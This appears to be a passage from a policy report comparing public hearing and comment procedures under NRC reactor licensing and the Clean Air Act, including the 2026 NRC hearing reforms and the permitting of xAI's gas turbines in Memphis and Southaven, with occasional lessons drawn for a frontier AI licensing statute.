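Even after the 1984 decision, the NRC made contentions harder to file. In 1989 it adopted most of the present admissibility tests, and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, arguing that some problems come to light only when the staff publish their safety and environmental reviews, long after the deadline for contentions. The D.C. Circuit upheld the tests in 1990, reasoning that the NRC could require people to study the application early and could apply stricter conditions to late contentions. But the court ruled only on the text of the regulation, and it left open a later challenge if the NRC used the conditions to exclude a material issue that nobody could have raised in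 time.

The other main dispute was about the form of the hearing. The NRC's rule *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) took effect that February and moved most reactor cases to less formal procedures. Parties could no longer demand answers or take depositions from each other, and had to disclose documents instead. They could cross-examine a witness only if the board thought this necessary for an adequate record. Several citizens' groups argued that section 189(a) requires a formal hearing.

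In *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States* (2004), the First Circuit upheld the rule without deciding whether the groups had read section 189(a) correctly, because it found that the new procedures met the APA's requirements for formal adjudication anyway. The APA gives parties no right to discovery, and it allows only as much cross-examination as "a full and true disclosure of the facts" requires. The NRC had assured the court that its own standard for cross-examination was no stricter. The judges warned that their decision would not protect the rule if the agency applied a stricter standard in practice.

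A formal hearing can therefore be much less like a trial than the term suggests. A drafter who wants parties to be able to take depositions, or to have a right to question witnesses, would have to write that into the statute.

### Changing a license that already exists

Reactor owners ask to change their licenses far more often than they apply for new ones, and most of the changes are minor. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress dealt with this in 1962 by letting the agency skip public notice of an amendment that involved "no significant hazards consideration". The NRC read this as also letting it put such an amendment into effect before holding a requested hearing.

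The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Sholly v. NRC* (1980). The Three Mile Island accident had left radioactive krypton gas in the damaged reactor's building, and workers could not clean up properly until it was gone. In June 1980 the NRC changed the license to let the operator release the gas into the air. Steven Sholly and other people living nearby had asked for a hearing, but the NRC found no significant hazard and refused to hold one before the change took effect. The operator vented the gas over about two weeks. In November the court held that the 1962 amendment let the NRC act without notice, and without a hearing if nobody requested one, but did not let it act before holding a hearing that an affected person had requested.

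The ruling alarmed the NRC because a single request could now hold up a routine change. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but Congress changed the law in January 1983, before the Court ruled, and the justices then set the earlier ruling aside. Under the new provision, now called the Sholly amendment, the NRC may put a license amendment into effect immediately, even while a hearing request is pending, if it finds that the change involves no significant hazards consideration. The people who requested a hearing still get one after the change takes effect.

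Under conditions Congress attached to the new power, the NRC must publish a list of proposed and completed amendments at least every 30 days and consult the state where the reactor is. It normally takes public comment on the finding of no significant hazard but can skip this in an emergency. The power did not take effect until the NRC had issued regulations on these points.

Under the test in those regulations, a change can go ahead before the hearing if it would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident the NRC has already analyzed, could not create a new or different kind of accident, and would not significantly reduce a margin of safety. The test determines only whether the change must wait for the hearing. The NRC must separately decide whether the amendment is safe enough to approve.

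Courts can review the finding. In 1986 the Ninth Circuit overturned such a finding for the Diablo Canyon plant in California, whose operator wanted to pack more spent fuel into the storage pools, and required the NRC to hold the hearing first.

The compromise is sensible for changes that an agency can reverse. It would not have helped the residents in *Sholly*, because nobody could recover the krypton after its release. An AI agency could use a similar test for routine model updates, but a later hearing would come too late if a developer had already posted a model's weights for anyone to download.

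### A last hearing before a new reactor starts

The NRC traditionally licensed a reactor in two steps, first with a permit to build it and later with a license to run it. People could ask for a hearing at each step. A company can now apply for a combined license that covers both, in which case people make most of their objections before construction begins.

In 1992, Congress added a pre-operation hearing to section 189(a), which gives the public a narrower opportunity to contest a plant before it starts running. At least 180 days before the company plans to load fuel, the NRC must publish a notice, and affected people then have 60 days to request a hearing. They can argue only that the finished plant does not meet, or will not meet, the acceptance criteria in its license, which are specific inspections, tests and analyses that the NRC approved in advance. The request must also make an initial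 showing, with evidence, of how the failure would leave the public without adequate protection.

Someone who thinks the criteria themselves are too weak cannot argue that in this hearing. Even a successful hearing request may not delay the opening, because the NRC can let the reactor operate during the hearing if it finds reasonable assurance of safety. The 1992 law also extended the Sholly amendment to combined licenses.

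This arrangement gives a company some certainty before it spends billions on construction. It works only if the agency can specify years ahead what a safe result will look like. Engineers can do this fairly well for a pump or a weld. It would be much harder for a frontier AI model, whose abilities may surprise even its developer.

### The faster hearings of 2026

Congress and the president have both pressed the NRC to speed up. Only one provision of the ADVANCE Act of July 2024 deals directly with hearings, and it applies to companies that want to build an already approved design at or next to an existing reactor site. The NRC must finish its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months of accepting such an application, finish any hearings within two years and decide within 25 months.

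Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, goes further by requiring the NRC to make final decisions within 18 months on any new reactor and within a year on keeping an existing one running. It also orders the agency to "streamline the public hearings process".

In November 2025 the NRC (2025) rescinded several hearing regulations that it considered redundant or inconsistent with statutes. It did not ask for comment, saying the changes were purely procedural. It published a proposal for the larger overhaul on March 3, 2026, and gave the public 30 days to respond.

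In its proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission mainly objected that evidentiary hearings generally did not begin until its staff had finished their review. It wanted hearings to start as soon as practicable after a board admitted a contention. That would leave time for two full rounds within the president's deadlines, one on the original contentions and another on any that arose later. A new contention would no longer count as pending before the board found good cause for its lateness, so nobody could hold up a license just by filing one.

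The proposal would also have had challengers put more of their evidence into their first filing. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*, a summary of the proposed deadlines, challengers would have had only 30 days to prepare that filing in most cases. Rulings on standing and on contentions would have come in separate rounds.

The law firm Pillsbury (2026), which has represented clients in these cases for decades, supported the aim of faster licensing but warned the NRC of "unintended and potentially counterproductive outcomes". The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, also favored faster hearings, but its *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden* objected to moving the burden onto challengers. The institute also thought the NRC was settling its hearing rules too early, while it was still rewriting the licensing regulations that the hearings would apply.

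By contrast, *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), from another law firm, Orrick, argued that hearings had remained long and costly despite earlier reforms, and that they sometimes led to lengthy litigation over issues that made little difference to safety or the environment.

The NRC received 33 distinct comments and conceded several points. Gayed reports that the NRC dropped both the separate rounds and the demand for more evidence at the start. It also added 10 to 20 days to several of the proposed decision deadlines and kept people's right to represent themselves. The NRC announced the final rule on October 30, 2026, and published it on November 3. The rule applies to proceedings whose notices appear on or after December 3, so older cases continue under the old procedures.

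The final rule sorts cases into Standard, Focused and Expedited tracks. The Standard track is for the most complex applications, such as one for a reactor whose design the NRC has not already approved. The Focused track covers most renewals and amendments, and the Expedited track includes small increases in a reactor's permitted power.

| | Old rules | March 2026 proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
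| Time to request a hearing | Usually 60 days | 30 days in most cases | 60 days (Standard), 45 (Focused) or 30 (Expedited) |
| What the first filing must contain | Enough facts or expert opinion to show a genuine dispute | More of the challenger's evidence on the merits | As under the old rules |
| Board's ruling on the request | 45 days after replies | 20 days after replies | 30 to 35 days after replies |
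| Start of the evidentiary hearing | Generally after the staff's review | As soon as practicable after the board admits a contention | Immediately after admission, unless the staff cannot yet take a position or a party plans to seek dismissal |
| Time for the evidentiary stage | About nine months in a nonbinding timetable, and longer on average | Strict deadlines | 135 days (Standard) or 110 (Focused), with extensions only in "extraordinary circumstances" |
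| Oral hearing | The default | When the board considers it necessary | No longer the default |
| Petition for the commissioners' review | 25 days | Faster review | 20 days |

Each notice must now include a target date for completing the hearing, which is 262 days after the notice in a Standard case, 217 in a Focused case and 147 to 162 in an Expedited case. The Standard and Focused schedules still appear to allow 32 days for answers and replies, so most of the time saved comes from later stages. Gayed estimates that most whole proceedings take 11 to 13.5 months, longer than these targets, presumably because new contentions can arise after the first round.

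The Focused timetable differs greatly from past practice. Under it, the board in the Pilgrim case would have had to decide the first round by October 30, 2006, only two weeks after it admitted the two contentions.

In the agency's announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that the rule "preserves public participation while making the hearing process more efficient". This is partly right, because the tests for standing and contentions have not changed, nor have the safety standards that applicants must meet. But volunteers like those at Pilgrim Watch now have 45 days instead of 60 to find experts and draft contentions on a license renewal. If they succeed, they may have to present their evidence before the staff publish a safety review that could support it. The law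 firm Morgan Lewis, on its nuclear regulation blog *Up & Atom*, also expects the deadlines to demand more work early in a case. A company with a legal department can manage this more easily than a local group.

The final rule also reverses the NRC's position on uranium enrichment plants, moving them to the less formal procedures it uses for most reactors even though section 193 calls for a hearing "on the record". *Citizens Awareness Network* gives the NRC a decent defense, since the First Circuit found that the less formal procedures met the APA's standard for such hearings. However, the court reviewed the 2004 version, in which an oral hearing was the default, and the APA allows written evidence in initial licensing only where it does not prejudice a party.

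Late contentions may be a bigger legal problem. Under the March proposal, the record would normally close when the board was due to decide the first round, and anyone with a later contention would have to meet the stricter test for reopening it. Gayed does not list this among the provisions the NRC dropped. In a renewal case, the record could close about seven months after the notice, possibly before the staff finished a review due within a year. A challenger who found a serious problem in that review could cite the 1984 *Union of Concerned Scientists* decision, in which the court refused to accept a chance to reopen the record as a substitute for a hearing.

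The NRC would probably reply that hearings test the company's application, which people can read from the start, and that in 1990 the D.C. Circuit allowed strict conditions on late contentions. That reply works for a defect visible in the application, but it is much weaker if the problem first appeared in the staff's own findings.

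## What does a statute secure when it says only that the agency "shall hold a hearing"?

A contested hearing takes place only if a qualified person requests one. For new reactors, section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act also requires a hearing even if nobody requests it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) "shall hold a hearing" on each application for a construction permit, after 30 days' notice in the Federal Register. That sentence does not specify who may speak, what the hearing must cover or whether it must end in a decision.

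The agency has met this duty in very different ways over almost 70 years. Boards of judges once held examinations that could last for years. Later the hearing became a set of papers that the public could read but not answer, and since June 2026 it has been a town-hall meeting. President Trump signed a law on December 3, 2026 that may have abolished the duty.

### A late check with no role for the public

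Congress added the mandatory hearing requirement in 1957, when commercial reactors were new and unproven. The Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was then both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) traces the requirement to concern in Congress that reactor licensing lacked transparency. A hearing in every case would make some of the agency's work public even when no neighbor had the money or knowledge to object.

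In 1962 Congress limited the mandatory hearing to construction permits, according to Morgan Lewis's *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*. A company that has built its reactor under such a permit can now get an operating license without a hearing unless an affected person requests one. The NRC also holds mandatory hearings on early site permits, which approve a location in advance and which it treats as partial construction permits. It holds them on combined licenses too, which it treats as containing a full construction permit.

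Licensing Boards conducted the early hearings and examined a wide range of issues in detail. Many took years, sometimes because the company had substantially revised its application. The agency was busy with these hearings during the 1970s but rarely held one in the three decades that followed.

In 1971 the D.C. Circuit held in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* that the Commission could not exclude environmental issues from its mandatory hearings, which already covered safety. The Commission responded in 1972 with regulations that required the presiding officer to judge whether the staff's environmental review was adequate and to weigh costs against benefits and reasonable alternatives. The officer, who was not one of the reviewing staff, also had to consider the final balance independently and reach a conclusion.

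On uncontested matters, the presiding officer did much less. The hearing came after the staff had finished their review and was meant to confirm that the review was sufficient, not to repeat it. In a 2005 decision, the commissioners gave the staff "prime responsibility for technical fact-finding on uncontested matters". The Breakthrough Institute complained in *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that staff were presenting evidence and recommendations from evaluations completed months earlier, and that the Act did not require such a rigidly formal procedure.

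The commissioners took over the hearings on combined licenses from the boards in 2010. In 2024 they approved a shorter process based entirely on written submissions. The NRC used it for Kemmerer Unit 1, a power reactor that TerraPower planned to build in Wyoming. Only TerraPower and the NRC staff took part in that hearing. A resident of Kemmerer could read the public documents near the end of the review, but the hearing gave her no way to comment on them or question anyone. She could have requested a contested hearing, but the deadline would normally have passed long before the staff published their findings.

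### The changes of 2026

To replace this process, the NRC first removed the environmental findings that dated from *Calvert Cliffs*, the 1971 decision that had broadened the hearing. It did so in *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule published on April 15 and effective May 15. The NRC read the decision as requiring environmental findings only if the hearing also had to produce safety findings. It had deleted its list of safety findings in 2007, so it concluded that it could now delete the environmental ones too.

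The April rule also deleted wording under which the NRC issued early site permits and combined licenses after conducting a hearing. The agency wanted to remove what it called the "historical but unnecessary link" between the hearing and the findings that support a license. It treated the rule as procedural and did not ask for public comment.

The policy statement followed on June 8, also without a comment period. The commissioners used it to assign mandatory hearings to the agency's top staff official, who may delegate them further. The agency announced in *NRC Modernizes Reactor Licensing Hearings, Moves Public Input Earlier in Process* (2026) that the new format applies even to applications already under review.

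| | Written hearing, as for Kemmerer | Public meeting under the June 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| When | After the staff finish their review | About 30 days after docketing, when the NRC accepts an application for review |
| Who runs it | The commissioners | A facilitator from the NRC staff, with at least one senior manager present |
| Who takes part | The applicant and the staff | Anyone who attends, for up to five minutes at a time |
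| What happens | The commissioners check the staff's review on paper | Usually up to an hour of presentations, then up to three hours of public questions and comments |
| What follows | A ruling on whether the review was sufficient | Two weeks for written comments, and a published summary of the meeting |

The staff should hold the meeting as close to the proposed site as practicable and generally not on the applicant's premises. Three hours is enough for 36 speakers if each uses the full five minutes. The staff are supposed to answer questions at the meeting where they can and the rest in the published summary, using only what they knew at the time of the meeting. Their duty toward comments is weaker, because the commissioners expect them to consider comments and incorporate them "as appropriate" but do not require them to explain why a comment made no difference.

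The NRC announced the first use of this format, for an application for a permit to build an advanced reactor, in *NRC Debuts Modernized Hearing Process* (August 5, 2026). Under the policy, people attending could, for example, tell the staff about a local hazard the application had missed and ask how the review would deal with it. They could not cross-examine the applicant or get a ruling on whether the application was good enough. Speaking did not make them parties, so it gave them no right to go to court if the NRC granted the permit.

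Anyone who wanted those rights still had to request a contested hearing. The NRC may announce the meeting in the same notice that invites hearing requests, so even on the longest of the agency's new tracks, a neighbor who first learned of a serious problem at the meeting would have only about a month left to find an expert and draft a contention.

### Does the Act allow this?

The NRC argues that the Act does not define "hearing" and that section 189(a) gives no direction about a mandatory hearing beyond the notice. It also argues that checking the staff's work was its own policy, which it can therefore drop. The NRC cites a 1957 study in which staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted the public to be able to give views early, without the burdens of a contested case. The study is fairly good evidence because it dates from the year of the amendment and describes something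 close to the new meeting.

The rest of the NRC's case rests on changes since 1957. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and assigned the promotion of nuclear power to another agency. The country now has 94 commercial reactors, and anyone can read most licensing documents online. These changes would be reasons for Congress to repeal the requirement, but they do not alter its meaning.

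They are also less reassuring than they look. Experience with existing reactors is less useful for judging a new type of design. The NRC's press releases also now describe its work as including "enabling the deployment of nuclear power", which is much milder than the old double role, but a critic could reasonably see a resemblance.

The best contrary argument starts with the preceding sentence of section 189(a), which provides for contested hearings, where someone other than the staff who reviewed the application makes the decision. If "hearing" means the same thing in both sentences, Congress wanted an independent decision-maker to examine every proposed reactor, including those that nobody opposed. Until 2026 either a board or the commissioners presided, and after *Loper Bright* courts may give some weight to a practice that old and consistent.

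Section 185b of the Act supports this argument. It provides for the NRC to issue a combined license "After holding a public hearing", wording that the *Nuclear Regulatory Modernization Act of 2026*, a bill in the House of Representatives, would replace. The phrase suggests that the hearing should inform the decision. People at a meeting held a month after docketing can tell the staff what to look into, but they cannot test an analysis that the staff have not yet done.

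The NRC can answer all of these points. Under *West Chicago*, the two sentences need not mean the same kind of hearing. A meeting at the start of a review still comes before the license, as section 185b requires, and "public hearing" describes a town-hall meeting better than an exchange of papers between an applicant and the staff. The NRC would probably win, but its policy statement does not address section 185b.

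It might be hard to get a court to decide the question. Only a party can appeal an NRC licensing decision, and if nobody contests an application, the only party that might appeal is the applicant, which has no reason to once it has its permit. So probably nobody can enforce the mandatory hearing in uncontested cases, which are the cases Congress created it for. A party to a contested case could perhaps raise the question after a final decision.

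A frontier AI statute with the same sparse wording would have the same weakness. The agency could hold a public webinar a month after a developer applied, before its own experts had evaluated the model, and argue that it had met the hearing requirement.

### Public access against an independent check

For the public, the new meeting is an improvement on the hearing it replaced. People can speak without a lawyer, proof of standing or an admissible contention, and they can do so early enough to influence what the staff investigate. Morgan Lewis advises applicants to expect more scrutiny and to follow the staff's answers closely, because public input could affect the technical review.

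How much the public lost depends on how useful the old check was. In a case like Kemmerer, the commissioners read papers from an applicant who wanted a permit and from staff who had already finished their evaluation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now considers another formal check on the staff "simply unnecessary". It points out that the staff consult the commissioners as needed during a review, and also consult the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts.

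This is plausible for a routine application. But staff who expect the commissioners to question their finished work have a good reason to explain it carefully, and that benefit is hard to measure. The advisory committee may also become a weaker substitute, because in November 2026 the House passed a separate bill that would let the committee decline to review issues it thinks do not merit its attention.

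The main argument against a hearing at the end of a review is that it holds up the permit in a way that a meeting at the start does not. At a House subcommittee session in July 2026, Representative Kim Schrier said that mandatory hearings had delayed three unopposed advanced-reactor applications and that three more were pending, according to *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*, on the website of her colleague Scott Peters.

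But the NRC could have added the early meeting and also kept a brief written review by the commissioners at the end, with a deadline of a few weeks. It preferred that its staff and commissioners spend their time on the main review.

People who live near a proposed reactor and are willing to attend a meeting are probably better off, but those who would never attend and relied on someone to review the staff's work are worse off. Most people exposed to a frontier AI model would be in the second group, because there is no nearby town where a meeting could be held.

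### Bills to end the mandatory hearing

Several bills in the current Congress would remove the requirement when nobody requests a hearing. The Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act has got furthest. Senators Tim Scott and Chris Coons introduced a version in May 2025, and Representatives Morgan Griffith, Kim Schrier and Marc Veasey introduced another that September. Under the act, construction permits would follow the arrangement that has applied to operating licenses since 1962. Affected people could still ask for a contested hearing.

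The bill would also let the NRC use informal hearing procedures, according to a June summary by Hill Heat (2026), a website that tracks congressional hearings. That could largely settle the old argument about whether section 189(a) requires formal hearings, including when someone contests a license.

Supporters say the public has plenty of other chances to be heard, and Representative Troy Balderson counted more than 20 in reactor licensing. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously in September 2026, along with five other nuclear bills. Ashley Finan of Columbia University wrote in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (2026) that she thought the six would last only if the NRC became more efficient without losing safety oversight or public confidence. The full House passed all six in November, as the committee reported in *Chairman Guthrie Applauds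 House Passage of Six Bills*.

The Nuclear Regulatory Modernization Act of 2026, which Representative Victoria Spartz introduced on July 13, would make much the same change and apply it to pending applications. The NRC would only have to publish 30 days' notice of its intent to issue a permit without a hearing. Spartz's office called mandatory hearings "obsolete". The bill had one co-sponsor and had not advanced since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation.

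The requirement may have ended when Trump signed H.R. 2347, a broad permitting bill. The White House announced the signing on December 3. Senators negotiating the bill had proposed a substitute text, the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, which included section 1501, "Updating Hearing Procedures". In a November statement backing the bill, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports nuclear power, identified that section as the Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act.

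If the signed text kept section 1501 in that form, the NRC no longer has to hold a hearing on a new reactor unless an affected person requests one. It could keep holding public meetings near proposed sites, but would not have to.

The substitute also included, as section 1502, the House's bill on uranium enrichment plants, which would remove section 193's requirement of a hearing "on the record". Precise wording can limit what an agency does with a hearing requirement, but a later Congress can still repeal the requirement.

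## How does the Clean Air Act put public comment into individual permits?

Under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, an agency publishes a draft permit and anyone may comment on it, without a lawyer or proof of standing. Congress required this in section 165, added in 1977, for permits to build a large new source of pollution, and in Title V, added in 1990, for permits to run one.

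State and local agencies issue most of these permits, under programs that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves. The Administrative Procedure Act binds only federal agencies, so the public's rights come almost entirely from the Clean Air Act and the state rules that carry it out.

### A hearing before construction

Section 165 applies in areas that meet national air quality standards. Its program, called Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD), is meant to keep the air in those areas from getting much worse. It covers any new plant that could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant.

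Nobody may build such a plant without a permit. Under section 165(a)(2), printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the agency cannot grant one until a public hearing has been held, with an opportunity for interested persons to make written or oral presentations on "the air quality impact of such source, alternatives thereto, control technology requirements" and other appropriate considerations.

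The Clean Air Act's hearing requirement is much more specific than the "shall hold a hearing" in the reactor provision. Section 165(e) also requires an analysis of the local air, normally based on a year of monitoring, and the results of that analysis must be available by the time of the hearing. A frontier AI statute could copy that clause by requiring developers to publish their test results before anyone has to comment on them. Section 165(c) gives the agency one year from a complete application to decide.

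The Act refers to a hearing that "has been held", but under EPA's regulations states need only provide an opportunity for one, so a state can skip the hearing if nobody wants it. The hearing is legislative-type rather than trial-type.

The words "alternatives thereto" let people argue that the company should build something cleaner, build it elsewhere or not build it at all. In a 2006 case about Prairie State, a coal plant planned next to an Illinois mine, EPA's Environmental Appeals Board held that an agency must consider and answer such comments but need not study the alternatives itself. By contrast, an agency preparing an environmental impact statement must examine alternatives itself. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted Prairie State to burn low-sulfur coal from farther away, but the Seventh Circuit upheld the permit in 2007. The court accepted EPA's distinction between requiring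 better pollution controls, which the Act demands, and requiring a different kind of plant.

EPA has recently allowed companies to build more before the hearing. In September 2025, it told air regulators in Maricopa County, Arizona, that a company could build parts of a factory that emit no pollution before getting a permit. EPA also planned to write this view into its regulations. The change saves companies time, but people who comment on a half-built factory have less chance of persuading an agency to refuse the permit.

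### A Title V permit, step by step

A Title V permit collects all the pollution limits that apply to a plant and adds monitoring to show whether the plant is meeting them. It generally does not create new limits. It lasts up to five years, and renewal goes through the same steps.

Section 502(b)(6) requires state programs to have procedures for "public notice, including offering an opportunity for public comment and a hearing". The programs must also provide review in state court for "any person who participated in the public comment process". This right to review is valuable because commenting on a nuclear license, as Texas found, does not give anyone the right to sue. EPA has enforced the review requirement. In 1996 the Fourth Circuit upheld EPA's refusal to approve Virginia's program, which let outsiders sue over a permit only if they had a substantial financial interest.

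Most of the time periods come from EPA's regulations in 40 CFR Part 70, but the 45-day and 60-day periods near the end are in section 505(b) of the Act.

| Step | Time allowed | What the public can do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A new plant usually has 12 months from the start of operation to apply, and the state has 60 days to reject the application as incomplete | Read the application, except for trade secrets |
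| Draft permit | No separate deadline, but the state must finish the whole process within 18 months of a complete application | Read the draft and a statement of its legal and factual basis |
| Comment | At least 30 days, with at least 30 days' notice of any hearing | Send comments, ask for a hearing and speak at it |
| Response to comments | No separate deadline | Read the state's written answers |
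| EPA review | 45 days from receiving the proposed permit | Wait |
| Petition | 60 days after EPA's review period ends | Ask EPA to object, if it has not |
| EPA's answer | 60 days from the petition | Go to a federal appeals court if EPA refuses |

These periods can overlap. For a significant change to a Toyota factory's permit, EPA's *Mississippi Proposed Title V Permits* lists a comment period from May 7 to June 6, 2025. The state sent EPA the permit during that period, and EPA's review ended on June 23, 17 days after comments closed. The petition period ran from June 24 to August 22.

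Such concurrent review saves about a month, but EPA could end up judging a permit without seeing the objections to it. A 2020 EPA rule addresses this by requiring a state that receives a significant comment to answer it, make any changes and resubmit the permit, which restarts EPA's 45-day review.

A state can issue a permit before the petition period ends. Mississippi renewed the permit for a gas pipeline station on February 25, 2025, the day after EPA's review ended, although EPA listed the petition period as open until April 28.

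### Answering comments and petitioning EPA

The 2020 rule also requires states to respond in writing to every significant comment on a Title V permit, whether it came by letter or at a hearing. When EPA issues a construction permit itself, Part 124 of its regulations imposes a similar duty, requires an administrative record, and provides for an internal appeal, according to the eCFR.

This duty requires an agency to do more than acknowledge comments. The Michigan Air Quality Division's *Response to Comments* (2023), on a permit for the Edw. C. Levy Co., answers forty sets of comments. It first gives any changes to the permit and the basis for each, then discusses the significant comments. The division had also extended the comment period after technical trouble at the online hearing, and phoned three people affected to tell them about the extension.

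Comments sometimes change a permit by identifying a technical weakness in the draft. In July 2024, Michigan let a lime plant in River Rouge burn coke oven gas, but replaced some of the draft's sulfur dioxide limits with a limit on the sulfur in the gas and required the company to test for it, according to *Air permit for Carmeuse Lime and Stone approved with changes* (2024).

Under section 505(b)(2) of the Clean Air Act, a later petition to EPA may rely only on objections that someone "raised with reasonable specificity during the public comment period", unless raising them then was impracticable or the grounds arose afterward. This requirement gives the state a fair chance to fix a problem, but a resident who writes only that a plant is dangerous preserves very little for a petition. She needs to identify the permit term that is wrong and the rule it breaks, usually within 30 days.

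Anyone may petition, including someone who lives nowhere near the plant. The petitioner must demonstrate that the permit does not comply with the Act. Under the 2020 rule, this means identifying the faulty term, the requirement it violates and the place in the comments where the issue was raised, and explaining why the state's answer was inadequate. EPA does not search for evidence on the petitioner's behalf. However, the Second Circuit held in *New York Public Interest Research Group v. Whitman* (2003) that once a petitioner has demonstrated noncompliance, EPA must object, even if it considers the defect minor.

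If EPA objects to a permit, the state has 90 days to fix it, and if the state fails, EPA must issue or deny the permit itself. But under section 505(b)(2) of the Act, a petition asking EPA to object does not suspend a permit that the state has already issued, so the plant can keep running. EPA also often misses its 60-day deadline for answering petitions, and petitioners then have to sue to get an answer.

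Courts disagree about whether people can use a Title V petition to argue that a state wrongly exempted a plant from section 165 when the company built it. In 2017 EPA refused to reopen such a question for the Hunter coal plant in Utah, saying that a Title V petition was the wrong place to contest a construction permit. The Tenth Circuit rejected that reading of EPA's regulations in 2020, but the Fifth Circuit accepted EPA's position the same year in a case about an ExxonMobil plant in Texas. People in much of the country therefore can't count on a second chance if they miss the comment period before construction.

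### Which changes reopen comment

A plant may change its equipment many times during a five-year permit. Part 70 sorts the resulting permit changes by how much they could affect compliance, and only the most important kind requires another round of public comment.

Administrative amendments include correcting a typing error, recording a new owner or requiring more frequent monitoring. The state has 60 days to act on a request and takes no public comment. It can let the company make the change as soon as the company submits the request.

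A minor modification must not violate any requirement or significantly change the plant's monitoring, reporting or recordkeeping. It also must not change an emission limit the state set specifically for the plant, or a limit the company accepted to avoid a stricter rule. The company certifies that its change qualifies. EPA gets 45 days to review it and neighboring states also receive notice, but the federal regulations do not require public comment. A state may let the company make the change on the day it applies, but the company bears the risk that the state later refuses.

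Any other change to a permit is a significant modification and needs the full procedure, with a draft, 30 days of comment, EPA's review and the right to petition. Relaxing a monitoring requirement is a common example.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally takes comment even on its finding that a reactor change poses no significant hazard. Under Title V, by contrast, a company that wrongly labels a change as minor may face no public scrutiny unless officials catch the mistake. This would be a serious weakness in an AI statute, because a developer could describe a new round of training as a minor update, and outsiders would have little way to tell whether it had made the model more dangerous.

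### Gas turbines for xAI's data centers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, powers its Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, partly with gas turbines. Some have been in Memphis itself, and a larger group is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In both places, the company ran temporary turbines without permits before it received permission for permanent ones.

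More than 30 temporary turbines ran in Memphis under a 364-day exemption, according to the Tri-State Defender, a local newspaper. The Shelby County Health Department held a public hearing on permanent turbines in April 2025, and in July it granted a construction permit for 15. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed on July 16 on behalf of the NAACP (2025) and Young, Gifted & Green, arguing that the temporary turbines had been illegal and that this undermined the new permit.

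The county's air pollution board took public comments before it heard the lawyers on December 15, the Memphis Flyer reported, and it dismissed the appeal by six votes to one. Hardiman (2025) reports in *While board finds xAI's air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical* that members were still uneasy about the turbines and that the decision might lead to a change of policy.

On July 25, 2025, xAI emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) about running turbines in Southaven while it built a permanent plant. MDEQ replied four days later in its *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025). It accepted that the turbines would be "mobile", because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary", because each would stay for less than 12 months. MDEQ therefore required no permit, so there was no draft permit for anyone to comment on. The turbines started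 up in August. Their number had grown from 18 to 27 by February 2026, according to Rozier and Lin's *State to hold permit hearing for xAI turbines in Southaven* (2026).

The permanent plant did need a PSD permit under section 165. xAI applied through a subsidiary, MZX Tech, to build 41 turbines of three models, which DeSoto County News listed when it announced the hearing. The company estimated that the turbines could emit more than 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants and 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

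The state was in a hurry to issue the permit. On December 22, 2025, an MDEQ official sent EPA a first draft and wrote that his managers wanted it out for public notice by January 15. An EPA email of January 14 mentioned a "rush to get this permit finalized". The Southern Environmental Law Center obtained both emails, which appear in Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit, Southaven community left with ‘dread’* (2026). MDEQ replied that this was ordinary scheduling and depended on completing the technical review. It also said the timing was partly tied to the one-year limit on the temporary turbines, so the exemption had put pressure on the permit review as well.

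The comment period opened on January 16, according to MDEQ's *enSearch Online*, the state's permit database. Five days later an ice storm closed roads and schools. On February 2, community groups asked for more time, and the state refused (NAACP, *Letter of Protest regarding Election Day Hearing*, 2026). The period closed on February 17 after 32 days, two more than the usual 30.

A couple of hundred people came to an evening hearing in Southaven. Rozier (2026) reported that it lasted two and a half hours and that nobody spoke in favor of the permit. Residents complained about pollution, their children's health and a constant hum from the turbines already there. The NAACP's *Comment on Draft Clean Air Act Prevention of Significant Deterioration Construction Permit* (2026) objected that the draft had not disclosed the 27 existing turbines.

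MDEQ sent its responses to the comments on Saturday, March 7. The state's permit board, whose members represent state agencies, voted the following Tuesday. Board members had received a 1,600-page file of public opposition only days earlier. Residents had five days' notice of the meeting, which was in Jackson, a three-hour drive from Southaven, on the morning of a primary election. The head of MDEQ answered that the board always meets on the second Tuesday of the month and that it had all the comments.

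All six board members present approved the permit. Officials said computer modeling, which EPA had also checked, showed the area would stay within air quality standards with the plant operating. Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* describes conditions that require pollution controls and emissions modeling. The company's representative said the permit went beyond what the law required.

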